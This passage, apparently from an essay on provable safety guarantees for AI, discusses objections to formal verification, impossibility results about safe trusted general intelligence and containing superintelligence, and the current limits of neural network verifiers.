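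Supporters accept many of the specific objections, including that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of difficulty. They reply that past experience may be a poor guide, because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics and attackers are becoming more powerful. Vibecheck strengthens the first part of this reply. But better mathematics helps much more with producing proofs than with finding out how the world works.

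A different criticism is that guarantees for very capable systems are impossible in principle. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. They prove that a system can't have both properties if people also trust it, meaning that they assume it is safe. The result depends on these strict definitions, and a useful system need not meet either perfectly.

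Alfonseca and colleagues argued from computability theory that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, disputes the popular reading that this makes it impossible to design complex AI without unintended consequences. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but programmers regularly prove that particular programs do. Verifying a fixed ReLU network on a box is decidable because the network has finitely many activation patterns, so the obstacle there is running time.

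As of late 2026, verifiers can provide such guarantees for small controllers and for limited properties of image classifiers. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, is a 2014 design, and none of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a large language model. Their new specification format can express properties that involve several networks at once, which would help with systems built from many parts. Guarantees for general-purpose AI also require a world model and a specification, which are still missing and which a faster verifier would not provide.
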